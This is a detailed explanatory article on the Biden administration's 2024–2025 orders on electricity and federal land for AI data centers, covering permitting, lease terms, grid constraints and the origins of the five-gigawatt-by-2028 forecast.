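# The Biden administration's 2024–2025 orders on AI data centers and power, and what they show about when officials expected powerful AI

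## How electricity for AI became a national security matter, October 2024 to January 2025

In the last months of his presidency, Joe Biden made supplying electricity to artificial intelligence (AI) data centers a matter of national security policy. On 24 October 2024 he signed National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25, the October memorandum), which, among other things, directed White House staff to speed up permits for data centers and the power plants that serve them. On 14 January 2025, six days before he left office, he signed Executive Order 14141 (the January order). It directed the Departments of Defense and Energy to offer federal land to private companies for very large AI data centers, with a target of full operation by the end of 2027. His successor, Donald Trump, revoked the order in July 2025.

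Power plants and transmission lines take years to build, so a government's plans for them may indicate when it expects powerful AI. Officials who want them ready by a fixed date have made some judgment about what companies will be doing by then. On a January 2025 press call about chip exports, Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, told journalists that many leading developers projected AI better than humans in fields such as physics and biology in the very near future, Good Morning America reported. Repeating that forecast doesn't show that he shared it or that the administration based its plans on it.

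"Powerful AI" can also refer to three different expectations. The scaling expectation is that leading developers will keep enlarging their computing projects and will need sites of several gigawatts by about 2028. An official could believe this without having any opinion about what the resulting systems could do. The strategic expectation adds that such systems will affect national power enough to make their location a security question. The human-level expectation is a much larger claim, that AI able to do almost any cognitive task a person can do, usually called artificial general intelligence or AGI, will arrive within a few years. A plan to build large sites could be good evidence that officials held the scaling expectation and still reveal little about whether they expected AGI.

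### Training, inference and the electric grid

AI companies use their computers for training and inference. Training produces a model by adjusting billions of numerical parameters, or weights, against a very large body of data, often for months. Inference runs the finished model for users. It consists of many separate requests, so a company can spread it over data centers around the country. In training, thousands of chips work on a single model and constantly exchange results, which is easiest when they are close together on short, fast connections. A frontier training run, one meant to match or surpass the best existing models, has therefore usually needed a great deal of power in one place.

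Ben Della Rocca, who led the drafting of the January order as a member of the National Security Council (NSC) staff, described the same division in ChinaTalk's *Energy*, an interview he gave after leaving government. He expected frontier training to need gigawatt-scale sites and everyday use of models to need a wider network of smaller ones. He said the computing used for frontier models was growing four- to fivefold a year, too fast for more efficient chips to offset the rise in power use.

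The need for a single site comes from engineering convenience and may not last. The White House's *AI Assessment* (2025), a paper on power and permitting, noted that developers were already training some large models across data centers in different places. The October memorandum gave the Department of Energy 180 days to start a pilot project on "federated" AI at frontier scale, an approach that spreads work over separate computers and stores of data. The better such methods worked, the weaker the case for putting several gigawatts in one place, but the January order still centered on the large single site.

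A watt is a unit of power, the rate at which something uses or produces energy. A megawatt is one million watts, and a gigawatt (GW) is one billion, about the output of one large nuclear reactor. Joseph Majkut, an energy specialist at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, discussed the Hoover Dam in CSIS's *Executive Order on AI and Energy Infrastructure* (2025), a podcast from the day of the order. He said the dam could produce roughly two gigawatts at full capacity and about one at the water levels of the time. His colleague Gregory Allen said on the same podcast that big AI data centers then used about 100 megawatts, and that companies had plans for sites ten times that size.

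A one-gigawatt site would use less than a tenth of one percent of the country's generating capacity, which CSIS's *The Biden Administration's National Security Memorandum on AI Explained* put at 1,250 GW. The problem is that this demand is concentrated. Majkut explained that a data center draws its power at a single point, around the clock, while new houses and electric cars spread their demand over a region. Owners have a strong reason to keep a gigawatt site running, since the chips inside it cost $20 billion by Allen's estimate. Utilities also tend to share the cost of new lines among all their customers, so one very large new customer could raise household bills. And the industry had little recent experience with rapid growth. Majkut said the American grid had grown by about 8 percent in total over the previous twenty years and would need to grow by more than 10 percent over the next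 five.

Connecting a power plant or a large user to the grid requires approval and equipment, together called interconnection. Engineers first have to study whether the local network can carry the added supply or demand without blackouts or unstable frequency, and what upgrades it would need. Applications wait in queues during this process. For power plants, the White House assessment put the typical time from request to commercial operation at under two years for projects from 2000–2007 and over four years for those from 2018–2023, with a median of five years for projects completed in 2023. In October 2024 the White House (2024) counted nearly 2,600 GW of generation and battery storage waiting in these queues, twice the country's existing generating capacity. Majkut concluded that the country had enough proposed plants, but its process was too slow to connect them all.

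Large users wait as well. According to the assessment, the biggest cloud companies (hyperscalers) were asking utilities for 300 to 1,000 megawatts within one to three years, and local grids were struggling to keep up. Because utilities treat their networks' weak points as sensitive information, a company looking for a site cannot easily tell where the grid has room. In Virginia, where utilities estimated that data centers had added 2.2 GW of consumption in 2023, transmission bottlenecks were already causing a slowdown.

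Other approvals can take just as long. The assessment gave an average of four years for building a new transmission line, about four years for a full federal environmental impact statement, and a year and a half to two years for an Army Corps of Engineers permit near federal wetlands. Companies can generally pursue these in parallel, but a power plant that joined the queue in January 2025 and waited the median five years would still not start up until early 2030, two years after the January order's target for full operation. To meet that target, a developer would have to find a plant that already had its approvals, or a faster way through the process. Some evidence suggested that reform could help. PJM, which runs the grid in much of the mid-Atlantic region, changed its procedures in 2022, and by May 2024 more than 300 projects totaling 26 GW had cleared the new process.

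### From the September meeting to the change of president

The White House had taken up the problem some weeks before the October memorandum, at a meeting with AI and power companies on 12 September 2024. The White House (2024) listed Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Jensen Huang of the chip designer Nvidia among the guests, along with executives from Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and the power companies AES and Exelon. The president's chief of staff, Jeff Zients, met them with the president's economic and climate advisers and the secretaries of energy and commerce.

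The officials who later did most to explain the policy in public were there too. Sullivan, the national security adviser, was the president's chief aide on foreign and military affairs. Tarun Chhabra was coordinator for technology and national security, and Ben Buchanan was the White House's special adviser on AI. Della Rocca attended as director for technology and national security. He later told ChinaTalk that he had not expected the job to involve reading environmental permitting law and watching law school lectures on the Clean Air Act, which he did in a secure room meant for classified work.

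The same day, the White House launched a Task Force on AI Datacenter Infrastructure to coordinate policy across the government. The National Economic Council, the NSC and the office of the deputy chief of staff shared its leadership. It was to advance data centers in line with "economic, national security, and environmental goals," work with developers to make sure agencies prioritized their projects, and look for places where federal law needed changing. The Department of Energy set up a team to deal with data center companies and offered them information on reusing closed coal plants, which already have grid connections. The Army Corps of Engineers agreed to identify existing nationwide permits that could speed construction. The hyperscalers reaffirmed their promises to reach net zero carbon emissions. National security was therefore one of several aims of the policy from the beginning,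 alongside climate and industrial goals.

Official documents disagree about when the task force began. Biden's January order, printed in the Federal Register as *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025), dates its announcement to 29 October 2024. That appears to be a mistake. The White House announced the task force in its account of the September meeting, and FedScoop, a news site on government technology, reported the announcement at the time. The January assessment also traces the task force to September. On 29 October the task force, by then almost seven weeks old, brought together power companies, grid operators and software firms to discuss how better computing, including AI, could shorten the interconnection queues. The date in the order probably came from the notice of that event.

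Biden issued NSM-25 between the two meetings. His 2023 executive order on AI had called for a memorandum on AI and national security, and officials told CSIS that early American strategy papers on nuclear weapons and space had inspired it. In that memorandum, *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, Biden (2024) reasoned that because AI development now depended heavily on computing, the country had to keep building the most advanced AI computing facilities to keep its lead. He directed the office of the White House chief of staff, together with the Department of Energy and other agencies, to coordinate efforts to streamline permits, approvals and incentives for AI infrastructure and for the clean power plants, transmission lines and high-capacity fiber that support it. They were to involve state, local and tribal governments and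 stay within the administration's climate goals.

Other passages dealt with power and computing more briefly. Biden asked the National Economic Council to assess, within 180 days, the competitive position of the American AI industry, and listed computing and its electricity requirements among the subjects it could cover. The Defense and Energy Departments and the intelligence agencies were to consider large-scale AI whenever they planned or renovated their own computing facilities.

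These powers were modest. CSIS pointed out that the executive branch could do little to increase funding without Congress, and took the word "coordinate" as a tacit admission that Congress, the states and local governments held much of the authority over budgets and regulation. It also saw the choice of the chief of staff's office, rather than the Department of Energy alone, as a sign of high political priority. But the fact sheet released with the memorandum, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Outlines Coordinated Approach to Harness Power of AI* (2024), covered chips, espionage, safety testing and researchers' access to computing, and did not mention electricity. Sullivan gave power more weight when he presented the memorandum at the National Defense University that day, warning that the country risked falling behind if it did not build quickly. In October, electricity was one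 item in a long document about AI and security, and did not yet have a policy of its own.

In *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security* (2024), Sullivan also previewed a "new global approach to AI diffusion." The Commerce Department set out that approach on 13 January 2025 in the diffusion rule, which expanded export controls on advanced chips and on model weights (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*). The White House argued in *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that the United States must not "offshore" a critical technology. Biden signed the January order the next day. Allen, on the CSIS podcast, called the rule and the order a "one-two punch" because the rule made it harder to build large data centers abroad, which made sense only if companies could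 find the power to build them at home. He also traced the order to the assignment that Biden had given the chief of staff's office in October.

The January order opened with the security case for building at home. Biden argued in the Federal Register text that domestic construction would help keep adversaries from gaining access to powerful future systems and using them against the United States, let the government continue using AI for national security work, and spare the country from depending on foreign infrastructure to develop and run AI. Chhabra repeated the points about adversaries and dependence to reporters (Parvini, 2025, *Biden signs AI order to allow energy resources to be built quickly*). This reasoning made transmission lines and permits a matter for the NSC. If the location of a data center affects who can use or steal the models inside it, then a power shortage that drives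 the data center overseas is a security problem. The order's other purposes included economic competitiveness, leadership in clean energy and low electricity prices.

The White House released its assessment of power and permitting on the same day as the order, as part of the economic study that Biden had requested in October. The full study was not due until late April. The assessment says that Biden signed NSM-25 "last month," when almost three months had passed, which suggests that some of the text was written well before the release.

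Biden's officials had good reason to finish early. Most of the deadlines in NSM-25 fell after his term ended, according to the American Institute of Physics's science policy news. So did the January order's deadline for choosing federal sites, 28 February. Trump took office on 20 January and revoked Biden's 2023 order on AI that day, according to the statutory notes in CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*. He left the January order in force for another six months, so his own appointees became responsible for meeting its first deadlines.

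## What the January 2025 order required

Most of those deadlines concerned what the January order called a "frontier AI data center." The Federal Register text defines this as a data center that a company could use to develop, within a reasonable time, an AI model that roughly matches or surpasses the state of the art at the time of development. The comparison can be based on either the model's performance or the amount of computing used to develop it.

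The definition therefore depends on how a site compares with its rivals and sets no level of ability that a model must reach. Biden did not mention AGI in the order. He wrote of "powerful future systems" and of the "powerful capabilities" that frontier AI might have, but described neither. The best-equipped training sites would have met the definition whether AI progress had stalled in 2025 or human-level AI had arrived two years later.

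Biden did not set a minimum size for the data centers either. The phrase "gigawatt-scale AI data centers" comes from the accompanying fact sheet, the White House's *President Biden Issues Executive Order to Advance U.S. Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), though Insurance Journal (2025) and other outlets attributed it to the order. The order's only figure in gigawatts describes spare capacity on power lines. When the Interior Department chose land for new power plants, it was to favor places near high-voltage lines that had at least one gigawatt of unused capacity or could reasonably be upgraded to that level. The drafters probably had data centers of about a gigawatt or larger in mind, since Della Rocca told ChinaTalk that the order was meant for gigawatt-scale training sites. But a smaller site could have qualified if it could train a leading model, and forecasts of five gigawatts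 for a single site do not appear in the order.

The definition depends on what a site is capable of, so a very large data center used only to run finished models for customers would qualify if its chips and internal network could also train a leading model in a reasonable time. It would not qualify if the company had installed a cheaper network that was adequate only for inference. Even if it qualified, the site would have struggled to win a lease, because applicants had to describe the frontier training they planned to do, and the quality of those plans was one of the grounds for choosing among them.

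A site could also fall behind during construction. At the four- to fivefold annual growth in computing that Della Rocca cited, the largest training runs at the end of 2027 would use roughly 30 to 55 times as much computing as those of June 2025, when the government was to pick the winners. A data center designed to match the leaders of 2025 would be far from the frontier when it opened. It might still meet the definition, because a smaller site can run for longer and better methods can produce a competitive model with less computing. But Biden set no date for applying the test and no penalty for a site that later failed it. Officials would have had to guess, two and a half years ahead, how large a frontier site would be.

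### Why the order used federal land

States and local governments normally decide where a data center can go. They also hold most of the authority over where power plants and transmission lines are built, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Data Center Energy Infrastructure* (2025). A president has little direct control over zoning boards and state utility commissions, but much more over land that federal departments manage. Della Rocca called the use of Defense and Energy Department sites the centerpiece of the order, because a company that builds there can bypass many of the state and local land-use permits that slow such projects.

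Building on federal land brings in the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of "major federal actions" before approving them. A company on private land may never have to deal with NEPA, but a lease of federal land is a federal decision. *Special Compute Zones*, a paper from the think tank Institute for Progress (IFP), argued that these reviews can delay energy projects for years. It criticized the order for opening federal land without a full plan for the permitting problems this creates. Della Rocca accepted that federal sites came with extra federal work, but said the government could speed up its own procedures.

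Biden's order required the Defense, Interior and Energy Departments to each assign staff to NEPA reviews of these projects. The Defense Department was to lead a "programmatic" review, which examines the effects common to AI data centers once, so that the later review of each site does not have to start from scratch. Agencies were also to look for categorical exclusions, which cover types of projects that do not significantly affect the environment. The White House described these as the fastest form of NEPA review. A 2023 law lets one agency adopt another's exclusions, so the Defense Department could use the Energy Department's, IFP noted.

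None of these steps removed Congress's requirement to consider environmental effects. Della Rocca warned that a project's opponents can sue over an incomplete review and win an injunction that halts work while the case proceeds. A legal shortcut that fails in court could therefore add more time than it saves.

State officials would also have kept an important role. Under the Clean Air Act, a company needs a permit before it builds a significant new source of pollution, and state or local agencies issue most of these permits. Even a data center that buys all its electricity may need a permit for its diesel backup generators. The Congressional Research Service found that in November 2025 Virginia listed 184 air permits linked to its more than 660 data centers, the great majority of them for backup engines. The January order could only direct the Environmental Protection Agency to contact state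 permitting offices within 30 days after winners were chosen, explain the projects and offer technical help. Gibson Dunn's *New Executive Order Outlines Program to Lease Federal Sites* (2025), a law firm's guide for developers, noted that the order also offered no way to speed up the many non-federal permits for transmission lines. The order did not arrange any coordination with the owners of local distribution grids, which states generally regulate.

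Before offering a site, each department had to confirm that it had the legal power to lease it. This could have been difficult for military land. *Siting and Powering Data Centers on Federal Lands* (2025), a presentation by the law firm Perkins Coie, explains that the relevant statute typically allows leases of less than five years unless the secretary of defense finds that a longer one is in the public interest. Even a five-year lease signed in mid-2025 would have expired in mid-2030, only two and a half years after the target for full operation. Few companies would spend tens of billions of dollars on those terms, so the program probably depended on the secretary making that finding.

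The Energy Department's powers vary by site. At Hanford in Washington state, where the government once made plutonium for nuclear weapons, the department acts under the Atomic Energy Act. It already leases part of Hanford to a power company, Energy Northwest, and the region's only working nuclear power station is there. Agencies can also use traditional long-term leases and choose tenants by competition, according to Perkins Coie's *Legal and Regulatory Considerations for Data Center Development on Federal Land* (2026).

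### From a list of sites to a working data center

Suppose that a company decided in January 2025 to compete for a site. It would first have had to wait for the government. By 28 February, the secretaries of defense and energy were each to identify at least three suitable sites, or six in all. (The Energy Department named 16 possible sites on 3 April, as Marshall reported in *DOE unveils plan to build data centers on federal land* (2025).)

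Many of the features the secretaries were to look for could help avoid slow approvals. A site far from federally protected rivers and wetlands may not need an Army Corps of Engineers permit. One in a region with clean air can get an air permit more easily, and one near a community that wants a data center is less likely to attract lawsuits. The secretaries were also to favor sites with level, stable ground, good telecommunications and no conflict with other national security uses.

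The most specific preference concerned electricity. The secretaries were to look for land near planned power plants that had a signed agreement to connect to the grid but had no buyer for their electricity and had not begun construction. Such a plant has already been through the interconnection queue. By 15 March, the Interior Department was also to list land suitable for clean power plants, with enough acreage, where feasible, to match the data centers' needs.

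The departments were to publish the sites' coordinates and technical details and invite proposals by 31 March. A company would then have had 30 days to choose a site and submit a schedule, a financing method, technical construction plans and a plan for eventually dismantling everything. It would also have had to describe its training work, labor standards and security measures, including who would have access to the site. Gibson Dunn advised interested companies to start gathering the material before the invitations appeared.

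After the competition closed, the departments had about two months to compare proposals. Biden gave them sixteen criteria, including secure funding, skilled AI staff, efficient use of energy and water, experience with similar construction, and whether the company had already won another site. The secretaries had to consult the attorney general about the effect on competition in the AI industry. Although a typical project would cost billions, they were to choose at least one proposal from a consortium of small or medium-sized organizations if a qualified one was submitted.

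On 30 June, the company would learn whether it had won. Winning only allowed it to apply for a lease and federal permits. Within the next 30 days, the departments had to begin consulting affected Native American tribes, and they were to try to finish consultations on endangered species within 90 days of starting them. Agencies were to issue every permit needed for construction by the end of 2025. A full environmental impact statement took four years on average, so six months was plausible only if the programmatic review and the exclusions covered most of the work, or if the company had picked a site with few complications.

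The lease would set a target of starting construction by 1 January 2026 and reaching full capacity by 31 December 2027. These targets apply to "AI infrastructure," which the order defines to include the power plants, storage and transmission lines that serve a data center, so the company would have two years to finish all of it. Morgan Lewis' *Biden Executive Order to Fast-Track AI Data Centers and Energy Infrastructure* (2025), a law firm's summary, treats the end of 2027 as the date by which the sites could be leased. One loosely worded sentence of the order permits that reading, but the lease terms plainly attach the date to full operation. Biden was less strict about power plants on Interior Department land, asking for them by the end of 2027 "or as soon as feasible thereafter."

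### What a company had to accept

In return for the land and quicker permits, the company had to accept ten sets of lease terms, including the dates just described. Another set made the company responsible for every cost, including some that others would normally bear. It had to pay a market rent, reimburse agencies for their environmental reviews and cover the eventual cost of clearing the site. It also had to pay for new transmission, even where a utility did the work. This addressed concerns about household bills. Biden separately asked the Energy Department to report within 180 days on how AI data centers affect electricity prices, with advice for state regulators on setting rates.

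The most demanding condition concerned clean power. By the time the data center was running, the company had to have bought enough new low-carbon generation to meet its needs hour by hour, from plants that could deliver electricity to the site. Many companies instead match their use over a whole year, which is much easier. A one-gigawatt data center uses 24 gigawatt-hours a day. A solar farm that produced the same amount on an average day would match that use over the year, but after sunset the data center would draw on whatever plants were running, including those that burn coal or gas. Under the January order, the company would need 12 gigawatt-hours from batteries, geothermal wells, nuclear reactors or other clean sources to cover a twelve-hour night. Biden said the condition was meant to keep the new demand from taking clean power from other customers, leaving the grid short or raising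 its emissions.

Gas-fired plants could qualify if they captured at least 90 percent of their carbon dioxide and stored it permanently. Tim Fist, a director at IFP, told ChinaTalk that nobody could install the technology in time. IFP argued that ordinary gas turbines had to provide much of the power in the near term and that the clean power rule put companies building in the United States at a disadvantage. However, the rule applied only to those building on federal sites. Gas was also slower than IFP's argument implied. IFP estimated that an efficient gas plant would take at least three years to build, so a company that won a site in June 2025 and ordered turbines that day would have missed the target too. IFP also noted reports that GE Vernova, the largest turbine maker, had sold out beyond 2030. Fist was more optimistic in the interview, estimating a couple of years.

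Della Rocca thought companies would need more than one source of power. For the years to 2028, he pointed to conventional geothermal plants and to solar power with batteries, which companies can build fairly quickly on western land the government has already studied. Both fit the clean power rule, but he acknowledged that solar and batteries could be hard to scale up in some cases. A company planning several gigawatts would have found it very difficult to meet both the rule and the 2027 date.

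The order required the company to meet security standards for its buildings, computer systems, supply chain and model weights. The weights need protection because anyone who copies them can run the model without paying to train it. The Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute, the government's center for testing advanced models, was to help choose the standards and write new guidelines for frontier training. The secretary of defense had a year to issue regulations, with penalties, to protect the computing hardware on military sites. The Energy Department was to impose the same rules on its own land as far as the law allowed.

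Fist explained to ChinaTalk why a government might attach such rules to land and permits. Defending a data center against a foreign intelligence service is expensive, and a company that pays for it may fall behind competitors that don't. If it gets electricity sooner in exchange, good security becomes a sensible business decision. Fist approved of that approach, but IFP judged the order's initial requirements too weak to stop the most capable attackers.

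The company also had to sign an agreement with the AI Safety Institute for joint research and testing of its models to identify national security and other serious risks. This requirement covered any model the company ran or stored at the site, even one it had trained elsewhere, but it did not give the institute power to stop a release. The company also had to report who had invested in the project and the models, and limit the role of anyone the secretaries considered a security concern.

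The order gave the government access to the company's models as a customer. The company had to offer them to federal agencies for national security uses at no more than the market rate, and take part in regular assessments of the models' security implications. The models also had to work with other systems as far as feasible, because officials wanted to avoid depending on one supplier. The company kept ownership of its data center, and nothing in the lease terms let agencies take over its computers in an emergency.

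The condition on chips was looser. A developer had to buy an "appropriate share," by value, of its most advanced processors from American factories, or prepare a plan to approve American-made chips for later use. Biden let the secretaries decide what share was appropriate. A company with more computing power than it needed for frontier training had to plan to rent the excess to startups and small firms on fair terms. Developers also had to explore geothermal power, long-duration storage, carbon capture and uses for waste heat.

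The order and its fact sheet differ on labor standards. The fact sheet listed prevailing wages and good labor relations among the obligations that the leases would impose, but the order's ten sets of lease terms do not mention them. They appear earlier in the order, along with apprenticeships and project labor agreements (union contracts for a construction project, agreed before hiring begins), as things that applicants had to plan for and that the secretaries would weigh when choosing winners. An applicant's promises could have ended up in its lease, but the order did not require that.

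### Grid connections, power lines and new generation

Much of the rest of the order concerned finding electricity for the companies that won sites. Within 60 days, the Energy Department was to start requiring grid operators to report where they had spare capacity. Some existing power plants do not use their full grid connection, and a new plant can share the unused part. A developer can also put solar panels or batteries at a coal plant and use the plant's existing connection, which the order called "clean repowering." Both methods avoid much of the wait for a new connection. The department was to give the winners the information on spare capacity, along with details of approved but unbuilt power projects, and to publish a ranked list of underused connection points within 120 days.

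Della Rocca thought it unrealistic, at least in the short term, to find places with three to five gigawatts of generation next door, so he did not expect companies to avoid relying on the grid by generating all their power on site. Transmission lines would let a data center draw on several sources, give it backup and allow its owner to sell unneeded power. But new lines take ten years on average, according to IFP, and some take more than twenty. IFP also found that Americans were building about 500 miles of new line a year, down from 4,000 in 2013.

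To speed up transmission, the order required the Energy Department to start by 30 September 2025 to use its existing powers to plan, finance and build lines. Della Rocca was most interested in several statutes that let the department partner in private transmission projects. He said an Obama-era analysis had concluded that these statutes might, in some circumstances, let a project bypass lengthy state approvals. He had in mind lines of dozens of miles connecting a data center to the grid. Biden also asked the department to consider declaring national interest corridors around the sites. In such corridors, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission can approve certain interstate lines if a state does not. As of December 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service, the department had not finalized any corridors.

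Transformers, which reduce the high voltage of transmission lines to a level a building can use, were another obstacle. Della Rocca estimated that they took two and a half to three years to arrive, so a company that ordered one after winning in June 2025 could have received it between the end of 2027 and the middle of 2028. Biden told the Energy Department to publish yearly forecasts of supply and demand and to consider buying transformers itself to resell later. Guaranteed orders might persuade manufacturers to expand their factories.

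The order gave geothermal power more attention than any other source. A geothermal plant uses underground heat to make steam and drive a turbine, so it can run day and night, which suits the hourly rule. The best resources are mainly in the West, where the federal government owns much of the land. By 15 March, the Interior Department was to name at least five "priority geothermal zones," if possible, and focus on issuing permits quickly there. It also had to study the effects of geothermal plants in general, look for categorical exclusions and assign staff to help with leases. Della Rocca hoped the zones would overlap with the data center sites.

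It was uncertain how much geothermal power could be available by 2028. Conventional plants need natural underground reservoirs of hot water, which are limited. Newer "enhanced" systems create a reservoir by fracturing hot rock and pumping water through it. IFP estimated that one group of three wells would produce about 10 megawatts, so a one-gigawatt data center would need about 300 wells. The oil and gas industry could drill that many, but the developer Fervo's pilot project had produced only 3.5 megawatts. Della Rocca expected enhanced systems to matter mainly after 2028.

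The order put nuclear power on a separate, much slower schedule. Within 180 days, the Defense and Energy Departments were to publish a joint list of ten sites, or as many as they could find, where new reactors could serve AI data centers by 31 December 2035. Plans for building the reactors were due within a year of the order. Della Rocca told ChinaTalk that he could not see new reactors solving the problems of the late 2020s. The list was meant to prepare for demand that officials expected to last well into the next decade, and it did nothing for the 2027 target.

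### Conditional duties and private money

The order set specific dates but qualified what agencies had to do by them. Each secretary had to identify three sites "if possible," and had to offer only those, "if any," that could legally be leased. The text also refers to "any winning proposals," so a department that received no good bids could have chosen none. The 2027 date was a "target," which a lease would set "subject to fulfillment of relevant statutory and regulatory requirements." Agencies were to issue permits by the end of 2025 or as soon as they lawfully could.

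Lawyers put some of this language in almost every executive order, because a president cannot override a statute or spend money that Congress has not provided. The last section includes the standard terms that the order depends on available funds and gives nobody a right to sue the government over it. Other qualifications went further. The secretaries were to impose the ten sets of lease terms only to the extent consistent with their authority and with "national defense, national security, or the public interest, as appropriate." If a secretary concluded that hourly-matched clean power would delay a militarily important data center, they could have cited those words to soften the rule without asking the president to change the order.

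The government offered land and faster permitting, but no money for construction. According to the White House fact sheet, companies would build, own and operate everything "at private expense." The closest thing to a subsidy was an instruction to agencies with lending powers to examine, within 180 days, whether they could use those powers to support these projects or factories that make grid equipment.

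A company might still have found the offer attractive. IFP calculated that a data center built around Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip of the previous generation, cost about $45,000 per chip, or $11,250 a year over four years, and that electricity added only about 5 percent to that yearly cost. At those prices, a developer has much more to gain from getting power a year earlier than from paying a little less for it. But accepting the lease terms made sense only if federal sites were faster. If a company doubted that they were, it could build on private land, where none of those terms applied.

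## Where the figure of five gigawatts by 2028 came from

On the day Biden signed the order, Tarun Chhabra told reporters that the leading AI developers would want training sites of up to five gigawatts by around 2028, according to KSL's *Biden signs executive order to ensure power for AI data centers*. Microsoft's data centers worldwide had a combined capacity of about five gigawatts at the start of 2024, the trade publication Data Center Dynamics reported.

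Chhabra gave five gigawatts as an upper figure and 2028 as an approximate date. He was describing what companies would look for, which might differ from what they could get. Gregory Allen left out some of these qualifications when he repeated the forecast on the CSIS podcast the same day. He said there would be demand for five-gigawatt data centers as soon as 2028, and spoke of the six federal sites as if all of them would be on that scale. Six such sites would need 30 GW, a figure that does not appear in Biden's order.

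### From growth in computing to growth in power

Ben Della Rocca started from the growth in computing used to train AI models. He told ChinaTalk that the rate, a four- to fivefold increase each year, came from "publicly available statistics." He forecast gigawatt-scale training runs after allowing for more efficient chips and "other countervailing factors," and he assumed that developers would keep training models in the same way. He did not go through the arithmetic in the interview.

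*Scaling Intelligence* (2025) gives the calculation in full. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a research body for the power industry, wrote this white paper with Epoch AI, a group that measures trends in AI. It came out seven months after the order, so the drafters could not have used it, but many of its inputs were already public. One was a 2024 estimate that the computing used to train frontier models had grown 4.2-fold a year since 2018 (90 percent confidence interval 3.6 to 4.9). Della Rocca probably had this estimate, or one like it, in mind.

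Power grows more slowly than computing for two reasons. Newer chips do more calculations per watt, and developers have let training runs go on for longer, so the same machines can do more of the work. EPRI combined these in a simple formula:

growth in power = growth in computing ÷ (growth in chip efficiency × growth in length of runs)

If training compute grows fourfold in a year while chips become 40 percent more efficient and training runs last 26 percent longer, the power needed grows by a factor of 4 ÷ (1.4 × 1.26), or about 2.3. This is close to the past growth rate. EPRI found that the peak power of the largest training runs grew about 2.2-fold a year between 2018 and 2025.

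How quickly chips will improve is harder to predict. Among nine widely used AI chips released since 2019, efficiency rose by 40 percent a year, but a larger set of graphics processors from 2010 to 2023 improved by only 26 percent a year. Nvidia's B200 is about 62 percent more efficient than the H100, which came out two years earlier, a gain of 27 percent a year. EPRI averaged the two long-run rates to get 33 percent for its low case. For its high case of 52 percent, it assumed that developers would also switch from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers over five years. Calculations with less precise numbers take less energy, though the model may not train as well.

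The length of training runs has a firmer limit. Many recent frontier runs had taken close to 100 days, after lengthening by about 50 percent a year since 2018. Chips and methods improve so fast that a developer shouldn't let a run last more than 14 or 15 months, because a rival could start later with better equipment, finish on the same day and have a better model. Competition pushes companies to finish much sooner, so EPRI assumed that runs would lengthen by only 10 to 20 percent a year. This assumption raises the forecast for power, because a developer that can't wait longer for a bigger run has to install more chips. EPRI's central estimate was that power would grow 2.6 times a year, with a range of 2.2 to 2.9.

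The calculation also needs a starting point, and either 0.1 GW or 0.3 GW is reasonable for early 2025. EPRI started from about 0.1 GW, based on the training runs that had produced the largest released models. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had trained Grok 3 on at least 100,000 H100s at Colossus, its Memphis data center, which had a peak capacity of around 150 megawatts. But released models lag behind the equipment that developers already have. By February 2025, Colossus had computing power equal to 200,000 H100s, by Epoch AI's count. EPRI expected the enlarged site to draw 300 megawatts (0.3 GW) from the grid by that fall, with gas generators filling the gap until then. Chhabra was talking about the size of sites, so 0.3 GW may be the fairer starting point, although it relies on a single unusually large data center.

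The table below covers three years from early 2025. The first row continues the growth rates of recent years. In the second, training runs lengthen by 15 percent a year, the middle of EPRI's assumed range. In the third, computing follows the middle of Della Rocca's range and training runs stop getting longer, so power grows faster than EPRI thought likely.

| Case | Computing, growth per year | Chip efficiency | Length of runs | Power (rounded) | Early 2028, from 0.1 GW | Early 2028, from 0.3 GW | Source of the rates |
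|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent trends continue | 4.2× | 1.40× | 1.50× | 2.0× | 0.8 GW | 2.4 GW | EPRI, past growth |
| Runs lengthen more slowly | 4.2× | 1.33× | 1.15× | 2.7× | 2.0 GW | 5.9 GW | EPRI, assumptions about the future |
| Runs stop lengthening | 4.5× | 1.40× | 1.00× | 3.2× | 3.3 GW | 9.8 GW | ChinaTalk for computing, EPRI for chips |

The results range from 0.8 to 9.8 GW, though none of the inputs is unreasonable. Tripling the starting point triples the result. Raising the growth rate from 2.0 to 3.2 quadruples it, because the difference compounds over three years. Chhabra's five gigawatts is close to the middle row if the calculation starts from Colossus, but no row reaches it if the calculation starts from EPRI's 0.1 GW.

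A lot also depends on whether "around 2028" means the beginning or the end of the year. Going from 0.1 to five gigawatts is a fiftyfold increase. Developers would have had to increase power 3.7-fold every year to reach it by the beginning of 2028, or 2.7-fold every year to reach it by the end. An official who read the public trend generously could have arrived at five gigawatts for late 2028, while a more cautious one would have said one or two gigawatts for the start of the year. EPRI forecast 1–2 gigawatts per training run by 2028 and 4–16 gigawatts by 2030.

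### Who else gave the number

Both the size and the date that Chhabra gave had appeared in a news report ten months earlier. In March 2024, the technology news site The Information reported that Microsoft and OpenAI might build a five-gigawatt project called Stargate, as Data Center Dynamics later recounted. According to IFP's description of the reported schedule, the fifth phase would be a single supercomputer using up to five gigawatts, which the companies might have running as soon as 2028.

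After the meeting of 12 September 2024, OpenAI gave the White House a document on the economic and security benefits of building five-gigawatt data centers in several states, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Pitched White House on Unprecedented Data Center Buildout* (2024). OpenAI said the sites were necessary for developing more advanced models and competing with China. It also promised tens of thousands of jobs and higher economic output, Business Standard's *OpenAI pitched White House on need of massive 5GW data center buildout* reported.

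OpenAI later attached the document to a letter to the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration. Data Center Dynamics found it short on specifics but reported some estimates. One site would cover 30 million square feet, hold about two million AI chips and cost $100 billion to build. Once running, it would bring in $40 billion a year and employ about 4,000 people. OpenAI gave the sums in 2028 dollars to allow time for construction. In September, an OpenAI source had told the publication that five gigawatts was "illustrative of the level of scale we and many believe is needed", not a definitive figure.

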